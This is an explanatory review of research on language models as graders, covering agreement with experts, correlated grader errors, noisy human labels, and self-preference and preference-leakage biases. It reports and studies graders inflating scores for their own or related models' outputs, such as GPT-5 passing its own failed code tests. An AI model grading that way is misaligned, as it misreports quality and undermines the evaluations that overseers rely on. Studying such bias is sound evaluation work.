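Some graders are more lenient than human experts, and others are stricter. In AIReg-Bench, five of the ten models rated compliance higher than the expert median on average and five rated it lower. The average error ranged from 0.225 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.742 points too high for o3 mini, which rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the expert median and only 1.7% below it. GPT-5's ratings were an average of 0.45 points away from the median, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its ratings were only 0.067 points too low on average.

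GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost identical Spearman correlations with the experts, at 0.842 and 0.838, but GPT-4o rated the excerpts 0.458 points too high on average. This makes GPT-4o riskier for a company checking whether a system complies. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" ratings, it became less lenient but did worse on all three of their other measures, so the instruction did more than lower every rating by the same amount.

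Most of the graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were harsher than the human raters. On six of the seven sets of material with graded scales, all three language models gave lower scores on average than the humans did. The gap was largest for essays by people learning English. Of the human labels, 36.3% were level 4 or 5, but no language model gave those levels to more than 4.2% of the essays. Luna and DeepSeek each matched the human label only about 15% of the time and Gemini 30%, while a single human rater matched the rounded average of the others 51% of the time.

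The graders and the humans were probably applying different standards. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, whereas the graders used rubrics that the researchers had written for the experiment. The raters may have followed conventions that those rubrics leave out. For instance, the top level for grammar is labelled "native-like", which a model may take more literally than someone marking learners' essays. The researchers call this explanation exploratory and propose testing it by giving graders sample essays for each level. Until someone does, the results are only weak evidence that language models are inherently strict. They more strongly suggest that a correction worked out on one task, such as adding half a point, may make scores less accurate on another.

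### Which criteria cause trouble

Factual accuracy is one of the harder things for graders to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Both the humans and the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, which here means that the article supports the summary's claims.

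They then fitted a statistical model to the human ratings and another to the models' ratings. Each predicts a rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater, how harshly raters treat that particular quality, and how hard it is to move up each step of the scale. What the prediction misses gives a measure of how hard a case is to judge:

hardness = average over raters of |rating given − rating expected|

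A case counted as hard for a group of raters if its difficulty was above that group's median. For consistency, 74.7% of ratings were hard for the models and 50.8% for the humans. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the models and 57.3% for the humans. Small models may make mistakes on consistency because they have to check each claim against the article. The number of digits and negations in a summary was among the features that helped predict which consistency cases would be easy for humans but hard for models, though the predictions were only modestly better than chance.

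Hardness measures how much ratings scattered in ways the statistical model couldn't explain, not how often they were wrong. Graders can all agree and still be wrong, so the low figure for coherence may mean only that the models judge it similarly. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but K-Bench's much larger graders differed far more on scientific accuracy than on communication, which fits the same pattern.

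Graders also have trouble with partly fulfilled criteria, as their weaker agreement with humans on three-option verdicts in ResearchRubrics suggests. The evidence on forbidden content is thinner, since the grader that overlooked an assistant's mention of its hidden rule is only one case. Such criteria are hard because a grader must search the whole output to prove that something is absent, while one passage is enough to prove that it is present.

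### Can a better prompt close the gap?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested five ways of prompting a grader. The simplest put the original rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. The second had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading. The third split a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fourth graded a list of required items one at a time and added up the results. The fifth used software to search for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial examples.

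The test material was school essays, responses to harmful requests (scored by how far the model complied), answers to specialised biology questions, and records of agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Humans had scored all of it, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the human ones, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. Some methods didn't apply to all four tasks.

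| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, one score | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Automatic prompt search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, perhaps partly because it had the grader answer the same question as the experts. Rewriting a rubric or splitting it into weighted parts can change what earns a high score, so that the grader agrees less with the experts even if it follows the new text exactly. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the automatic search overfitted its prompts to the artificial examples.

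Judging each criterion separately can also reduce a grader's error. It did so for all three smaller models on the biology questions, where experts worked from lists of up to 22 items. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, from 0.263 to 0.155. The two larger models did slightly worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance. All five graders are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about current graders.

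A few people without expert training also graded some of the material. On the essays, GPT-4.1's scores were about three points out of 100 closer to the experts' scores than those of three administrative assistants were. On the biology questions, its advantage over three research assistants was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. Six people are too few to settle much, but the comparison is useful because experts are scarce, so the realistic alternative to a model is often a non-expert.

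### Graders that are wrong together

The RAND results include an extreme case of misleading agreement. With the automatically chosen prompt for DNA orders, four of the five graders had the same error, 0.188, and the same test statistics to four decimal places, most likely because the prompt led all four to give the same scores. They would then have agreed almost perfectly with each other, even though each was much further from the biologists than it had been with the original rubric.

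Shared errors also occur with ordinary prompts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* added a fourth grader, Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. If language models make certain errors because they write out their reasoning, Jev should make different ones. The table gives the average weighted kappa among the four graders, between the graders and the human label, and between one human rater and the average of the others.

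| Material | Grader with grader | Grader with human label | Human with other humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats between personas | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

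In every row, the graders agree with one another more than with the human label. Shared severity could produce some of this agreement, since graders that are all too strict will tend to agree. To test this, the researchers took the 12 wrong answers that Jev was most confident about on each set of material, 84 in all, and checked what the three language models had answered. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error. To estimate the rate expected by chance, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%, so shared severity explains only about half of the repetition. Using each company's more expensive model reduced the repetition rate only to 94.8%.

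Some of these "errors" may be due to wrong labels. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so the graders may have sided with a reasonable minority. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, shared somewhat fewer errors with the language models (86.5%, against 47.9% expected). On the learners' essays, it came much closer to the human labels than they did. The overlap is therefore not inevitable, although nobody has explained why the Decider did so well on the essays.

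Humans seem to have trouble with different cases than models do. In the summary ratings, human and model estimates of quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.371, but their estimates of which cases were hard had a correlation of only 0.089. When Cong and colleagues kept just the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092. A model grader can thus rank outputs much as experts do and still be unreliable on cases that experts find easy, and a second model would often misgrade the same cases.

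### The experts' scores have errors too

Experts differ in severity just as graders do. In AIReg-Bench, one of the six legal experts rated 0.917 points too low on average and another 0.600 points too high. That gap of about 1.5 points is wider than the 0.97 points between the strictest and most lenient models. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that measures agreement among several raters, was 0.651 for all six experts and 0.786 without those two. Marino and colleagues rightly kept them in, because dropping experts after seeing their scores would have made the reference ratings look more certain than they were. For one credit-scoring system, the three experts' ratings were 1, 5 and 5, so a grader that gave it a 1 would match one expert exactly but be four points from the median.

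The way researchers round averaged human ratings can change how closely a grader appears to match them. In the set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the averaged human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. With halves rounded up, the Decider scores the essays 0.46 levels too low, but with halves rounded down, it scores them only 0.004 levels too high.

Human ratings may also suffer from the halo effect. In the set of assistant replies, correctness ratings correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness ratings, so they may not measure correctness separately. A rule that gives fixed scores without reading a reply matches 60% of these labels, more than any of the three language models did. For the long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer can match 68.1% of the labels, while the language models, which read the answers, matched 65% to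 72%. A grader's match rate with such labels, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove how well it judges the criterion.

The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of graders. In the summary ratings, removing the ten smallest models raised the correlation with human estimates of quality from 0.371 to 0.408. Then using only the experts, instead of a mix of experts and crowd workers, raised it to 0.688. On four of the six sets in the table that had several human raters, the graders matched the human label slightly better than one rater matched the others. This comparison favours the graders a little, because the label they are compared with averages one more rating and so is less noisy. But when people agree this poorly, we can't tell from a grader's distance from the label whether it is worse than a careful human.

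## Do graders favour their own outputs, or only appear to?

Some graders do favour their own outputs, but much of what researchers have reported as self-preference has other causes. A grader may score its own outputs highly because they are good, because it scores everything highly, or because it can't tell good outputs from bad ones. K-Bench's estimate that Sol overrated its own work by 0.83 points accounts for the first two causes, but not the third.

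### How a fair grader can look biased

Suppose four graders each score two answers out of 10, one of their own and one from another model, and a perfect reference gives the score each answer deserves.

| Grader | Own answer: deserved, given | Rival answer: deserved, given | Own score minus rival's score | Own score minus deserved score | Own excess minus rival's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
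| Strong and accurate | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 6, 7.5 | 6, 7.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Unable to judge | 4, 6 | 8, 6 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Self-preferring | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Only the last grader favours itself. Comparing the score a grader gives itself with the score it gives its rival also flags the strong grader, whose answer is better. Comparing the score it gives itself with the score it deserves flags the lenient grader instead. The last column, which works like K-Bench's estimate, flags neither of them but makes the grader that can't judge look the most biased towards itself. That grader gives everything a 6, so it overrates every weak answer, including its own. One way to show that it doesn't favour itself is to give it another model's weak answer, which would also get a 6.

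Leniency made a grader appear to favour its own outputs in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a 2026 paper on explaining the inner workings of neural networks. The paper had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 grade descriptions written by agents built on four models. Gemini scored its own descriptions 0.67, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.60. But Gemini also scored GPT-5.4's descriptions 0.10 higher than GPT-5.4 did, and Claude's 0.09 higher.

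### From win rates to gold judgments

Early studies compared a grader's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) did this with news summaries and also tested whether models could recognise their own. All three models tested could do so more than 50% of the time. When the models were trained to get better or worse at this, their self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This made self-recognition an influential explanation for self-preference, but the comparison of scores still could not separate bias from real differences in quality.

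Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to remove quality by comparing each grader with a gold judgment, the combined choice of three unrelated models. They assume that a grader picks its own answer over a rival's with probability σ(δ + b). Here δ is how much better its answer really is, b is its bias towards itself, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased grader would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the average gap:

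DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Self-preference can be measured as the win rate a grader gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. Subtracting the gold win rate can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave it 50.0%. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

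DBG scores are hard to compare across pairs of models, because the same bias has less effect when one model is much better. With a bias of b = 0.5, a grader gains 12 percentage points against an equally good rival (δ = 0) but only 2 points against a much weaker one (δ = 3). The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a DBG score of 0.6 points, but it already had a 92.4% win rate under the gold judgment, which left little room for inflation.

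The gold judgment is also only moderately accurate. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked it against human choices on 100 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 74. Chance alone would produce 54 agreements, so kappa is about 0.43. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% and 63%, but a three-point error is as large as many of the DBG scores for bigger models.

The largest DBG scores came from the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1, so Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend larger graders. But a grader that chooses at random gives itself half the wins, so if its answers should win only 5% of the time, its DBG score will be 45 points even though it has no preference for itself.

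### When the grader's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, general-knowledge and coding questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. To measure harmful self-preference, the researchers kept only the questions that the grader had got wrong and the rival had got right:

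harmful self-preference = times the grader picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its answer is wrong and the rival's is right

When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time in general knowledge. When it preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two was right, its choice was correct 96.6% of the time. Both maths figures can be true because, when only one answer was right, it was usually the model's. If the model is right on 96 of 100 such questions, and picks its own answer on all 96 and on 86% of the other four, it makes only about three mistakes.

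Stronger models generally had more harmful self-preference by this measure, particularly in maths and general knowledge. However, the measure covers only questions that the grader itself got wrong, where it is least able to judge anyone's answer. A high figure may therefore mean that the grader can't recognise the right answer and would make the same mistake if another model had written the wrong one.

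### Separating the causes with a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted one equation to absolute scores, with a separate term for each cause:

score = constant + grader's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference + effect of the quality being scored + error

Sensitivity is how much a grader's score rises when the human score rises by one point. A grader that gives everything a 6 has a sensitivity of zero, so it shows no self-preference under the equation. The self-preference term applies only when a grader scores its own output, and the family term only when it scores one from another model in its family. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers on qualities such as correctness and completeness. Three trained human raters also scored every answer.

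The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no such effect, and Llama 3 8B gave its own outputs lower scores than predicted. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a typical effect was about 0.02. That is small, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Noise in the human ratings could produce an effect of this size. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, though all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noisy ratings make a grader look less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a model's answers are 0.04 better than average and noise halves the estimated sensitivity. The equation will then attribute 0.02 to quality and 0.02 to self-preference. This would raise the estimates for strong models and lower them for weak ones, which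 partly fits the results. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise can inflate their estimates. They found similar effects when they replaced the human scores with those of unrelated models, so noise is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### A matched control

The strongest challenge to the earlier findings comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They take a question on which the grader's answer lost to a reference answer, according to a program or a panel of models. They record how likely the grader is to choose its own losing answer over the reference. Then they replace that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and ask again. If the grader favours its own work, it should make the mistake more often when the losing answer is its own:

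excess = P(grader chooses its own losing answer) − P(grader chooses another model's losing answer)

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, including both of the Chen studies and the one on news summaries, using 16 models and nine datasets. They conclude that uncertainty about which answer is better accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. On maths questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, for example, it gave its own answer a 54.1% chance of being the better one. With another model's wrong answer, that fell to about 34%. The remaining excess is 20 points, so the control removed 63% of the original figure. (The original figure is lower than the 86% in the earlier study, and this test had only 20 questions.)

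The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of these reductions over 50 of the 54 tests, leaving out the four on news summaries, so it doesn't mean that nine graders in ten are unbiased. Some reductions exceed 100% because the grader chose its own losing answers less often than other models', and these offset cases where self-preference remains. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The conference's lay summary of the paper misleadingly describes 89.6% as the share of reported instances in which self-preference is absent, but 28 of the 54 tests still show a statistically significant excess.

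The average also hides a pattern that matters when choosing a grader. The table gives results for one model family, Qwen2.5, on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Size of grader (parameters) | Chooses its own losing answer | Chooses another model's losing answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
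| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest graders were practically guessing, which explains the huge DBG score of the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The largest was a far better grader, but it was about twice as likely to choose a losing answer if the answer was its own. With the control, self-preference grows with model size, which reverses the earlier trend. An average that includes small models therefore understates self-preference in the large models that people mostly use as graders.

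### How far to trust the correction

Two answers that lose to the same reference may not be equally bad. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers are probably better than many of those in the control, so part of its excess preference for its own answers may reflect real quality. Roytburg and colleagues found that graders and their matched models had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. Their results were also similar when they included only models of comparable ability or only answers with the same mistake. These checks are reassuring for maths, but less so for open-ended instructions, where one losing answer can be much better than another.

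Poor matching can also hide self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' losing summaries. The more likely explanation seems to be that the other models' summaries were better, though the two graders may be biased against their own.

Roytburg and colleagues also argue from entropy, a measure of how undecided a grader is. Graders were about as undecided over their own losing answers as over other models', which the researchers take as further evidence against self-preference. This argument is weak because entropy is the same whether a grader has a 30% or a 70% chance of choosing an answer, so a grader could switch from rejecting an answer to favouring it without changing the entropy.

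In all of these tests, the grader chose between two answers instead of checking one against a rubric, so neither the 89.6% nor the remaining excess applies directly to rubric grading. The evidence from absolute scores is mixed. *Play Favorites* found a small effect for some models, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in rubric scores for answers from three generators. After removing differences that humans or unrelated graders also saw, its estimates of family preference were all within 0.035 standard deviations of zero.

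Most of these graders are also at least two years old, and biases change between generations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, has almost disappeared from this year's language-model graders. Self-preference may not have declined in the same way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders ranked them, even after corrections for position and generosity. This comparison controls for quality as the outside graders judge it, but a grader may rank its own answers higher only because they tend to cite the kind of evidence it rewards in any answer.

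### Why would a grader favour its own text?

Some evidence suggests that graders favour their own outputs because they recognise them, but a model can favour an output without identifying its author. Panickssery and colleagues found a link between self-recognition and self-preference, but this could also arise if a model answers yes to "did you write this?" for any output it rates highly. Pombal and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found stronger self-preference on outputs that graders recognised as their own, which fits either explanation.

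Telling a grader who wrote an output has had different effects in different experiments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), graders gave their own outputs an average of 5.16 when these were labelled as their own, but 4.60 when they were labelled as another model's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%. A model may not connect its product name with itself, whereas the word "self" is unambiguous. Hiding names isn't enough to prevent self-preference, since the medical graders favoured their own answers even without them.

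A simpler explanation is that graders favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that graders favoured low-perplexity text more than humans did, and that a grader's own text tends to have low perplexity. A grader could therefore favour its own outputs merely because they are predictable to it.

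But familiarity doesn't seem to explain all self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the grader, self-preference remained clear on coding tasks but nearly vanished on health conversations.

Style also contributes to self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Rewriting may also have evened out differences in quality, so style may not account for the whole fall. Self-preference also fell when the researchers trained two different models on the same data, as one would expect if graders favour text that resembles their training material.

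### Relatives and students

If familiar style and training data matter, graders should also favour related models. *Play Favorites* found that the Claude and GPT graders favoured models from their own families, but did not find this preference in the Llama and Mistral graders. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, family preference was about as large as self-preference. The evidence from graders that also read images is weaker. Four Qwen-based models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings, but if each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so by chance about 7% of the time.

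A grader can favour an otherwise unrelated model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three larger models then graded the students against one another.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. The difference is expressed as a percentage of that average, then averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher grades it and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1%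 for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may have favoured similar outputs, or Gemini may have caused most of the bias in both of its pairs. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it averages over both graders.

Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how closely the graders were related to the models that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the grader and the writer of the data | Preference leakage score |
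|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the grader's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher. Training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, rather than on its answers, produced a score of only 5.2%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

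These graders were no better than chance at recognising their own students' outputs, so their preference can't depend on knowing the author. Yet a small classifier identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time, so the outputs carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the students' answers to remove those traces reduced the preference. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting neutralised style and to 9.8% when it neutralised format.

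Preference leakage is easy to overlook because the grader and the generator can come from different companies. A developer who trains a model on GPT's answers and then grades it with GPT may see a higher score partly because the model has learned to write like GPT. Outsiders can rarely check for this, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

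## Does grading one criterion at a time remove self-preference?

Grading one criterion at a time doesn't remove self-preference, although it seems to cause less of it than asking a grader to pick the better of two outputs. There was good reason to hope for a larger reduction, because a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains a comma, leaves little room for subjective judgement, and a grader that sees only one output can't choose its own over another model's.

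Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in April 2026 and later revised. Twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) answered the same prompts. Each model then graded all twelve sets of answers, one criterion per call.

The prompts came from three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The 177 problems from LiveCodeBench are programming tasks, and running the code shows whether it passes each test. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of which need judgment, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five of the graders as the reference.

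### Counting the failures a grader misses

Pombal and colleagues start from criteria that an output fails according to the reference. The overestimation rate is how often the grader marks these failed criteria as met:

overestimation rate = failed criteria marked as met ÷ all failed criteria

For a criterion that penalises a fault, the equivalent error is to overlook the fault. The researchers then compare the grader's rate on its own outputs with its average rate on the outputs of unrelated models:

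ratio = rate on own outputs ÷ average rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated. A second version of the ratio puts those models in the numerator to measure family preference.

In this invented example, every generator fails 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria:

| Grader | Misses on own failures | Misses on others' failures | Ratio | Extra points for itself |
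|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to everyone | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lenient, more so to itself | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| Strict, less so to itself | 4% | 1% | 4.0 | 0.9 |

The ratio correctly shows no self-preference in the first grader. But it is three times as high for the third grader as for the second, even though the third gives itself only a fifth as many extra points. A ratio therefore means little without the rates used to calculate it.

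### Results on the three benchmarks

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
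| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios exceed 1, but most are weak evidence on their own. Among the largest models of the five families, only Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B have a 95% interval that excludes 1. The claim that graders can be up to 50% more likely to pass their own failures is based on GPT-5's ratio of 1.47. GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures (21.9%), compared with 14.9% of other models' failures. The interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, and the ratio would have been 1.05 if GPT-5 had passed two fewer of its own failures.

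The twelve results together are stronger evidence. If each ratio were equally likely to fall on either side of 1, at least 11 of 12 would exceed 1 only about 0.3% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the graders marked the same answers and often make the same mistakes.

Some of the low ratios on IFEval don't show that a grader is fair. When its own output failed a criterion, Gemma 4B marked the criterion as met 98.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for other models' output. Because the ratio divides the first figure by the second, it could not have exceeded 1.04. Gemma 4B still got 89% of all verdicts right, because most criteria were met.

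More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference either. Raising Claude Sonnet's reasoning effort from the default to low increased its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also increased its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to 1.56 (interval 1.15 to 2.08). Higher settings gave similar results. Extra reasoning may help a grader find other models' mistakes more than its own.

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 on LiveCodeBench comes from wrongly passing 128 of the 337 tests it had failed (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% of the tests unrelated models had failed. Its grading accuracy was still 97% because it had failed only 337 of about 5,800 tests. The 128 false passes would add about 2.2 points to its true score of 94.2%. If it had missed its own failures as rarely as other models', false passes would have added about 0.1 points.

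The reported interval for this ratio, 16.57 to 24.58, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests, which treats each verdict as independent. But a grader that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will probably pass it on many tests. Each problem has about 33 tests on average, so the 337 failures may come from only a few dozen programs.

### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to spot?

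A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism, because it compares rates measured on different outputs. GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than a weaker model's.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers can mislead. Models from four families chose between answers written by those families, and no model judged its own output. On this comparison, Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16.0 points and Yi appeared to disfavour its own by 0.4, but these differences mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. Comparing different graders' support for the same answers showed that Qwen and Yi both favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

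Like the first comparison, the overestimation ratio keeps the grader fixed and changes the outputs, so Pombal and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains their results. They measured how hard each output was to grade by the average accuracy of all twelve graders on it, then compared outputs of similar difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the graders judged with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 4B's. Difficulty does explain part of GPT-5's high ratio. At most levels of difficulty where GPT-5 had failures, its ratio was between 7 and 15. At the easiest of these levels, it missed none of its failures.

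The researchers also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet, 7.14 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.33 against Qwen 235B, and none of the intervals went below 3.07. Each comparison used the same tests for both models, so GPT-5's ratio can't be high only because it failed harder tests.

However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may still be repeating its own misreading of a problem when it grades. Average accuracy across twelve graders can't rule this out, because a program can be easy for most graders to judge but hard for the one that wrote it. A better control would be another model's program with the same mistake, similar to one of the checks Roytburg and colleagues used for pairwise grading.

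*Elmes* (2026), which tests automatically written rubrics for teaching tasks, reports a possible example of self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro misread a question while tutoring, and human experts gave it low marks for relevance but an average of 3.936 out of 5 on other teaching qualities. As a grader, Gemini gave itself 4.008, more than any other grader gave it, even though other models noticed the error. The researchers call this severe self-preference, but Gemini could have given itself the same score without favouring its own work if it misread the question again while grading.

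The score is inflated either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. For instance, rewriting an answer in a different style wouldn't help a grader detect a mistake it would also make.

### When other graders supply the reference

On HealthBench, only half of the twelve ratios exceed 1. GPT-5 missed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 1.54. The Llama models missed a smaller share of their own failures than of unrelated models' failures. Llama Maverick, for example, missed 17.0% of its own and 24.1% of the others.

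Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on final scores by taking the gap between a grader's score and the reference score for each generator, then subtracting that grader's average gap. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than its average gap would predict (interval 4.1 to 5.2), and Gemma 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The researchers describe a clear pattern of graders favouring themselves, but five of the twelve scored themselves lower than predicted, and the interval excluded zero for four of those five.

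Gemma 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points, probably in part because it grades poorly. Its answers were among the weakest, so failing to tell good work from bad would raise the scores it gave itself. It also underrated GPT-5, the strongest generator, by 12.5 points. Six of the other graders, including both Llamas, overrated Gemma 4B's answers too, by 3 to 5 points. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a similar result for eleven models in conversations about images. After adjustments for each model's ability and severity, all eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the weakest model.

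Poor grading is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's result. The two Claude graders also scored GPT-5's answers above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the reference scores for those answers may be slightly too low. Correcting for that would still leave a bonus of about three points.

The ratio and the score can also conflict. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of only 0.80, yet it gave itself 2.6 extra points. One reason may be that it failed more than twice as many criteria as GPT-5, so missing even a modest share of those failures adds a lot to its score.

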